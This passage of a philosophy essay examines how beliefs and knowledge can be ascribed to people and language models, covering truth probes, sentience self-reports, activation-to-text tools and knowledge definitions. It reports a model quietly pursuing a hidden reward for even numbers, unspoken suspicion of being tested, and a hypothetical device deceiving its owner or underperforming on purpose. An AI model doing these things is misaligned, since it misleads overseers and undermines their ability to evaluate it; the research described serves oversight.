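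The objection works well against a probe run in only one setting, but researchers could also vary the stakes and read the activations each time, which might reveal more than behaviour alone. Suppose a model recommends screening a patient only when missing a case would do serious harm. Perhaps its estimate of the patient's risk stayed the same and it took the harm into account, or perhaps the prospect of harm led it to treat the patient as ill. Its recommendations would be the same either way, just as the ice-cream seller's bets fit more than one credence. A reliable reading of the estimate could separate the two explanations. Friedman and Duede say that designing suitable data for such a probe would be a research task in itself.

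A change between contexts also wouldn't prove that the state was only an acceptance. Beliefs can vary with context too if a mind keeps them in separate fragments, as David Lewis seems to have done with his beliefs about Nassau Street.

### The case for looking inside

Goldstein and Levinstein are more hopeful about internal evidence. Friedman and Duede quote them as saying that evidence from behaviour is much more limited for language models than for people, but that "we have perfect internal access to LLMs". They argue that language models meet the conditions of each of the main philosophical theories of representation.

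Two of Goldstein and Levinstein's examples bear directly on belief. In the first, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses the same internal features for a concept in English, French and Chinese, and deals with the particular language only at the end. We would expect this if the model represented propositions as well as sentences. In the second, Adam Shai and colleagues trained models on sequences from a process with hidden states, a little like hearing a series of coin tosses without knowing which of several biased coins is in use. The models' activations came to represent how probable each hidden state was, given the sequence so far. Goldstein and Levinstein describe these representations as, in effect, the models' credences.

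However, "perfect" access gives researchers only the numbers inside a model, and they still have to work out what those numbers represent. Goldstein and Levinstein also think beliefs require stable dispositions to act, and they find the evidence for such dispositions inconclusive. They therefore need evidence from behaviour too, though they give more weight than Friedman and Duede do to what researchers have already found inside models.

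David Chalmers has proposed a research programme, which he calls *propositional interpretability*, to explain AI systems in terms of their attitudes to propositions. One of its goals is a "thought log", a running record of what a system believes and wants. For a model that screens patients, the log might include a strong wish not to miss a case and a credence of 0.6 that a particular patient has kidney disease. A truth probe provides much less, because it only classifies the sentences that researchers give it. It does not reveal which propositions the model is considering, or whether the model believes them or is only imagining them.

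### Checking what models say about themselves

A less ambitious use for probes is to check a particular self-report. Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, asked models from three families about 50 questions such as "Is it true that you have subjective experiences?" They asked the same questions about humans and about language models in general. The models said that humans were sentient and that they themselves were not. Training might have taught the models to deny sentience whatever they believed, so the researchers looked for signs of a different answer in the models' activations.

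The researchers trained probes on questions with known answers, such as whether humans can get bruises. A probe trained only on honest answers might just learn to predict what the model is about to say. To prevent this, they repeated the questions with an instruction to always answer "Yes", and again with an instruction to always answer "No". They added questions about things models probably know but tend to deny knowing, such as how to make illegal drugs. The table gives average results for a logistic regression probe on one model, Qwen3-32B.

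| Who the question is about | Model's probability of saying "Yes" | Probe's probability that "Yes" is true |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Language models in general | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| The model itself | 0.12 | 0.07 |

The probe gave no sign that the model was hiding a belief in its own sentience. When the researchers told the model to answer "Yes" every time, it complied, but the probe's average for claims that the model was sentient stayed below 0.25. A probe based on the difference between averages did much worse, with its average rising from about 0.15 to 0.79. The instruction also shifted the results of a probe based on Bürger and colleagues' two directions. So a method that handles negation may still fail when someone tells the model what to say.

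The logistic regression probe also passed a test on new subjects. It had been trained only on questions about drugs, weapons and violent crime, but when the model denied knowing about fraud or cybercrime, the probe indicated that the denials were untrue. However, the probe may just have learnt to answer "Yes" to questions worded in this way, because the researchers had assumed that the model possessed all the dangerous knowledge they asked about in training.

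Kaiser and Enderby think their approach satisfies accuracy and use, partly because the probe's readings stayed fairly stable when the model had to give false answers. This stability is good evidence that the probe was not just predicting the next word, but poor evidence of use, because the model's answers changed while the state the probe was reading hardly did.

The possibility that a probe tracks common opinion is especially troublesome here, because nobody can train a probe on models known to be sentient. If a model's training texts mostly describe language models as not sentient, a probe that tracks common opinion would also match the model's denials. Misunderstandings can affect the readings too. Some models were surprisingly ready to say that they could see or hear, and the probe's readings often matched these claims, but the models' written reasoning suggests that they had taken "you"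 to mean the user.

Cameron Berg and colleagues found in 2025 that a Llama model was more likely to claim to be conscious when the researchers suppressed internal features associated with deception and role-play. That might mean its usual denials are lies. Kaiser and Enderby suggest that suppressing these features may instead have changed what the model believed. A method for exposing a belief may alter it, a difficulty Smith and colleagues also met when they tried to label lies. A model that sincerely denies being sentient could also be wrong.

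### Turning internal activity into text

A probe detects only what researchers trained it to detect. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool from Anthropic that comes closer to Chalmers's log. One copy of a model receives an activation h and writes a description of it in English. A second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the error ‖h − ĥ‖², where ĥ is the reconstruction. The reconstructions captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations.

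The descriptions can earn this reward without being true or even readable. The researchers kept them readable by first training both copies on summaries written by Claude. They checked some descriptions by editing them. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had instructions containing a formula that rewarded even numbers, and a user asked it for a random odd number. It almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The descriptions indicated that it knew even numbers earned a reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the text, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change of the same kind.

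This is better evidence of a belief than a reading alone, because changing what the model apparently believed about the reward changed what it did. But small changes to the prompt altered how often the model gave even numbers, and the researchers could not reproduce the behaviour in the public version of the model.

Researchers can also use the tool to look for a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions from 50 random points in each of Claude's responses and flagged the response if any description mentioned a test. They flagged more than 5 per cent of responses on 10 of 16 sets of test questions. On seven of those 10 sets, Claude never voiced any suspicion. They also flagged two of 50 real coding conversations, both about designing tests.

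No one can observe how strongly Claude suspected a test, so the researchers checked whether their measure moved in the expected direction. It rose when they pushed the activations towards those of a model that had been told it was being tested, and fell or stayed the same when they rewrote the questions to look more like real requests. But a figure of 20 per cent does not mean Claude had a credence of 0.2. On a scenario about blackmail, the tool also detected less suspicion than Claude had openly expressed.

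The descriptions also contain many false statements. For a text about Korean history, one description named a source that the text never mentioned. Statements about general themes were right more often than statements about details, and those that recurred from word to word were more likely to be true. These findings concern statements about the text, which are much easier to check than statements about what the model is thinking. The copy that writes the descriptions is also a capable language model, so it may infer things that are not in the activation, just as a powerful probe might have computed the Othello board itself.

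Related tools have similar problems. An *activation oracle* answers questions about an activation, such as whether the model knows that it is in a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some and found that rewording a question could shift the oracles' scores by 10 per cent. One oracle, asked about a response on electronic locks, confidently made up an explanation about memorable brand names. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of a different method, which reads out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. In preliminary tests, the improved version was more reliable at revealing the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

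Anthropic is investing in such tools partly because written reasoning may be becoming less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The company already runs monitors based on translating internal activity into text descriptions, but as of December 2026 its interpretability team did not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A monitor can be useful even if many of its alarms are false, as long as someone investigates them. Ascribing a belief to a model based on one of these descriptions requires similar checking, for example by editing the description and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes to match.

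## Can we ascribe knowledge without establishing belief?

It can seem fairly clear what someone knows even when it is unclear what she believes. In 1966 the philosopher Colin Radford described Jean, who is certain that he has never learnt any English history. When quizzed on it, he feels that he is only guessing, but he correctly says that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603 and gets many other dates right too. Surprised, he concludes that he must have learnt some history after all. Radford thought that Jean had known that Elizabeth died in 1603 without believing it.

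If that is right, knowledge does not require belief, and an observer can ascribe knowledge without establishing belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways to resist this conclusion. One can deny that Jean knows the date, perhaps because he has no justification from his own point of view, or say that he believes it without realising. David Armstrong thought the case too unclear to test a theory of knowledge, and Radford replied that perhaps it was clear.

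### What people say about the examinee

In *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2011) surveyed people on a university campus about this question. Each person read one story and judged either whether its main character knew something or whether she believed it. In their version of Radford's case, a student has studied the date of Elizabeth's death many times. When the teacher announces that one minute is left, she panics, remembers nothing, and writes "1603" as a guess.

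Two other stories adapted the cases of Ben and Juliet, with Juliet now prejudiced against student athletes. In another, a woman watches a silly horror film about aliens that hatch in taps, then shouts in alarm when her friend goes to pour a glass of water. In the last, a husband refuses to accept overwhelming evidence of his wife's affair. Thirty people answered each question about each story.

| Story | Said the character knew | Said the character believed |
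|---|---|---|
| Examinee | 87% | 37% |
| Prejudiced professor | 63% | 23% |
| Film-watcher | 83% | 30% |
| Absent-minded driver | 67% | 50% |
| Self-deceived husband | 87% | 67% |

The difference was statistically significant in the first three stories. Nearly everyone ascribed both knowledge and belief to a man who had watched a tree fall in his garden, so a general reluctance to say "believe" does not explain the difference. But 77 per cent said yes when asked whether the examinee *thought* that Elizabeth died in 1603. "Think" is the everyday word for much of what philosophers call belief, so this weakens the result in the examinee's case, unless people took "thought" to mean "guessed", as Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel suggest.

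They explain the pattern with Ryle's idea that knowing is a capacity to get something right, whereas believing is a tendency. A juggler may be able to keep six balls in the air and still drop one on most attempts. Likewise, Ben can remember that the bridge is shut, but he tends not to. On this account he knows it is shut, and his belief is at most in-between.

Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief*, agree that the examinee knows the date but argue that she also believes it. She does not consciously endorse it, but it is stored in her memory and presumably guides what she writes. They compare her panic to the packing around a fragile glass, which keeps the glass from breaking when it is hit but leaves it just as fragile.

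They first repeated the experiment with the same people answering both questions, and about half said that the examinee knew the date but did not believe it. They then tried to get people to think of belief as something a person can have without being aware of it. One method was to explain the word in the question. Another was to add a classmate who had studied just as hard but slept through the exam, and to ask first what the classmate believed.

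| How the researchers asked about belief | Knew and believed | Knew but did not believe |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 29% | 51% |
| Explained as still holding the information in her mind, even if she could not access it | 61% | 20% |
| Plain question, after one about the sleeping classmate | 47% | 19% |

Explaining the word "believe" in the question comes close to telling people the answer, since anyone who thinks the student knows the date will presumably agree that she holds the information. The sleeping classmate version is better evidence because it leaves the word unexplained.

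Rose and Schaffer suspected that disapproval of the prejudiced professor had distorted people's answers about her. They replaced her with an absent-minded professor who thinks, on reflection, that it is Saturday but behaves as if it were Wednesday. The share who ascribed knowledge fell from 76 to 51 per cent and the share who ascribed belief rose from 19 to 40 per cent, which narrowed the gap from 57 to 11 percentage points.

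*On Second Thought* (Kneer, Colaço and colleagues, 2021) later replicated the original pattern for the examinee, with more than 80 per cent of people ascribing knowledge and about 30 per cent ascribing belief. Making people wait, paying them for accuracy, asking for their reasons and encouraging analytical thinking made no detectable difference. So people probably did not answer carelessly, though they may still have had conscious belief in mind.

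A case from Dylan Murray, Justin Sytsma and Jonathan Livengood's *God Knows (but Does God Believe?)* (2013) is harder to explain in that way, because its subject, Karen, has not forgotten anything or panicked. Her parents taught her that the earth is at the centre of the universe, and she still holds that it does not go round the sun. In a physics exam, she marks "the earth revolves around the sun" as true. Of the participants, 46 per cent said that she knows the earth revolves around the sun but does not believe it.

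Buckwalter, Rose and Turri (2013), in *Belief through thick and thin*, respond by distinguishing two senses of "belief". A *thin* belief only requires representing something as true, while a *thick* belief requires more, such as endorsing it or acting on it. They report that when they asked whether people like Karen think the proposition is true "at least on some level", the answers fitted the view that knowledge requires belief. But Karen may not regard the statement as true, since she may only know what her teacher wants to read.

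Much of this dispute is about what "believe" means, and an observer often doesn't need to settle it. In the examinee's case, the observer needs to know whether "1603" came from her memory. A single correct date could be luck, but Jean gave many. If a blind guess had a one-in-fifty chance of being right, the chance of three correct guesses in a row would be one in 125,000. His answers are therefore good evidence that he learnt the dates, whether or not he now believes them.

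### Accounts that seem to ask for less

Timothy Williamson argued in 2000 that knowledge is more basic than belief and justification, and that philosophers should stop trying to define it in terms of them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge-First Theories of Justification* illustrates one attraction of this view with a lottery. Long odds alone don't justify you in believing that your ticket has lost, but reading the result in a newspaper does. The difference seems to be that the newspaper lets you know that the ticket lost.

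People often ascribe knowledge without first asking what someone believes. In Dennett's example, a man watches someone load a gun, and we say he knows it is loaded. But Williamson still holds that whoever knows something believes it. An observer may therefore infer the man's belief from his knowledge instead of the other way round, but she still has to find out whether he noticed and understood what was happening.

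The view also makes it harder to check what evidence someone has. Williamson holds that a person's evidence is just what she knows, so an observer would have to work out what she knows before judging whether her other beliefs are justified. Some versions go further and hold that a belief is justified only if it is knowledge. If the stream had dried up by the afternoon, Malcolm's friend, who saw water in the gorge that morning, would then have been unjustified in believing there was still water there, which many philosophers find implausible.

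Reliabilists assess a belief by how reliable the process behind it is. On this view, an observer can rely on Jean's record and ignore his lack of confidence. Most reliabilists still require belief, but someone who accepted the capacity account could drop that requirement and ask only whether Jean reliably produces the right answer.

Either way, the observer has to find out which process the examinee used and then decide how to describe it. The observer could say she used her memory, her memory under pressure, or her memory of a date she had recited a few hours earlier, and each may have a very different success rate. Philosophers call this the generality problem. A complete record of her past answers would not solve it, because the observer would still have to choose which answers to count.

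Crispin Sartwell argued in the early 1990s that knowledge is simply true belief, with no justification required. An observer would then not have to find the basis of the belief. *'Knowledge is True Belief' Rebutted* (Aikin 2010) sets out Sartwell's case. One of his examples is a parent whose son is charged with murder. The evidence against the son is growing, but the parent has faith in him, and he is innocent. Sartwell thinks the parent knows that he is innocent.

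He also argues that if justification matters only because it helps us reach the truth, it is a test for knowledge and not a part of it. If it matters for its own sake, knowledge combines two goals that can conflict, which he thinks would make the notion incoherent. Aikin seems right to reply that being a good sport also combines two goals that can conflict, playing well and playing by the rules, without being incoherent.

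Aikin's counterexample is a gambler who loves the number three, bets his house on it and wins. The casino may let him say that he knew it would come up, because only the result affects the payout, but his wife has more reason to object to that claim. There may also be a looser sense of "know" that requires only true belief. When someone planning a surprise party for Eugene asks "Does he know?", they don't care how he found out. Nolte, Rose and Turri point out in *Experimental Evidence that Knowledge Entails Justification* that some experiments which seemed to show that people ascribe knowledge without justification never asked about justification, so participants may have assumed it was there.

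Even if Sartwell were right, his account would help the observer less than it appears to. Sartwell says that a lucky guess is not knowledge because a guess is not a belief, and that a belief must belong to a wider system of beliefs. So to tell a gambler's guess from a belief, the observer would need to know a good deal about what else the gambler thinks. On this account, the doubt about whether Jean believes the date becomes a doubt about whether he knows it.

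Gettier cases are a separate difficulty because they arise even when an observer has established that a belief is true and justified. In one example, James sees a robot that looks exactly like a dog and believes there is a dog in the field. His belief is true because a real dog is hidden a few feet away. Most philosophers say he doesn't know there is a dog in the field, because he is right only by luck. The observer has missed a fact about the field rather than James's mind, and she could discover it by walking over and looking. People without philosophical training draw a similar distinction at least some of the time. FORRT's *Knowledge and Assertion in 'Gettier' Cases* describes a large replication in which participants were 1.86 times more likely to ascribe knowledge in ordinary cases of justified true belief than in Gettier-type ones.

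### Looking for knowledge in a physical system

In *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (2021), Alex Flint, an independent AI safety researcher, tried to identify knowledge without relying on the agent's point of view. He wanted a test that someone could apply to any physical system without first deciding whether it has beliefs. His example is a robot vacuum cleaner that might have developed a sophisticated understanding of human psychology. Its owner would want to know, and might then switch it off. She could not safely rely on its answers if it had reason to deceive her, or on how it bets, because it might lose money on purpose to seem less intelligent.

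He considered four definitions and found a counterexample to each:

- *Resemblance*: a thing contains knowledge if it looks like what it is about. But a map stored as zeros and ones looks nothing like a coastline.
- *Mutual information*: a thing contains knowledge if its state reduces uncertainty about the state of something else. But light from its surroundings leaves tiny traces on a rock, so a rock would have a great deal of knowledge.
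- *Digital information*: only stable, readable states count, such as the bits in a computer. But a video camera left running would then know more than a person.
- *Sensitivity of action*: a thing contains knowledge if what it does is tuned to the way the world is.

Flint (2021) explains the last of these with go-karts in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*. One kart uses a camera to plan for the next bend. Another drives straight until it hits a wall, corrects its course a little and carries on. Suppose someone froze the world just as each kart entered a right-hand bend, and swapped the bend for a left-hand one. The kart with the camera would already have begun to turn right, so it would do worse than if it had been approaching a left-hand bend all along. The swap wouldn't affect how well the other kart did.

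Flint proposes to measure knowledge by that loss. If the kart with the camera normally takes the left-hand bend in 8 seconds but needs 14 after the swap, it has lost 6 seconds, and the kart that bumps into walls has lost none. Averaging over many such swaps would measure how much each kart has learnt about its surroundings. The test avoids the problem with the video camera, because adding a recorder to the simpler kart would not affect how it drives and so would not change the result.

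The test measures how far a system is committed to the world being a certain way, not whether it is right. A kart fooled by a painted wall into expecting a left-hand bend would also do badly if someone moved it elsewhere, so an observer would have to check separately that the kart does well where it is.

Flint's own counterexample is a ship whose crew draw an accurate map of a coastline. The ship sinks before anyone uses the map, so the map never affects what anybody does. Yet it would be strange to say that the crew had learnt nothing about the coast. The example also matters for the vacuum cleaner, because its owner wants to know what it understands about psychology before it acts on that understanding.

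Counting what someone *could* do with the map does not fix the physical definition, because a sufficiently patient engineer could also reconstruct the bends from the recordings on the simpler kart. This is the same problem as with the video camera. One could limit how much work the reader may do, since a map takes much less effort to use than raw recordings. But the limit would have to depend on who is reading and what they want to do, so the definition would again rely on an agent's abilities and goals, which it was supposed to do without.

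### Five definitions for language models

Researchers often say that a language model knows a fact if it correctly completes a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is …". *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar et al., 2024) compares this practice with five philosophical definitions of knowledge, which it adapts to models. It counts a model as believing a proposition if the model gives that proposition high confidence compared with the alternatives.

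| Definition | What a model needs in order to know something | How researchers could test it |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | A true belief that is consistent with its other beliefs, and belief in everything that follows | Ask about a sample of the consequences |
| Justified true belief | A true belief with a justification | Trace the answer to training data, or check the model's reasoning |
| Knowledge as basic | The proposition is in its store of knowledge | No useful test yet |
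| Intellectual virtue | A true belief that it holds only because it aims at the truth | Look for evidence in its training data and internal workings |
| Predictive accuracy | A belief that leads to mostly correct beliefs on relevant matters | Ask about the relevant consequences |

The first and last definitions are the easiest to test because a researcher needs only the model's answers. But the first is too strict as it stands because, like the ideal of perfect rationality, it requires an agent to believe everything that follows from its beliefs. The third is meant to represent Williamson's view, but on one reading it implies that a model knows whatever it says, true or false, which Williamson would not accept. Fierro and colleagues recommend using the other definitions.

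Fierro and colleagues try the definitions of knowledge on a small model, Llama-3-8B, using the proposition that platypuses are mammals. The model says that platypuses are mammals and have fur, but also that platypuses lay eggs and mammals do not. They conclude that it fails the test of true belief, because the last two answers together imply that platypuses are not mammals. It passes the test of predictive accuracy, since "mammals do not lay eggs" is usually a good guide.

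The failure is less clear than they suggest. People say that birds fly even though they know penguins don't, and the model may have meant its remark about mammals the same way. A follow-up question about exceptions would have helped settle this. So even a definition that needs no internal evidence requires the observer to interpret what the model means.

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists. Both groups tended to favour the definitions based on justification and virtue, which are harder to test. Only 11 per cent of the philosophers thought that the language models of the time knew anything, compared with 34 per cent of the computer scientists.

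Llama passes their test of justified true belief. When they asked it to explain step by step whether platypuses are mammals, it listed the features of mammals, compared them with those of the platypus and handled the exceptions correctly. They conclude from these correct steps that the model knows. But correct steps show only that there are good reasons for the answer, just as there were for Ingrid's belief about the neighbourhood. The model had already given the same answer without explanation, and it may have been repeating something it had often met in its training texts. In that case its justification depends on how trustworthy those texts were, and the explanation is no evidence of that.
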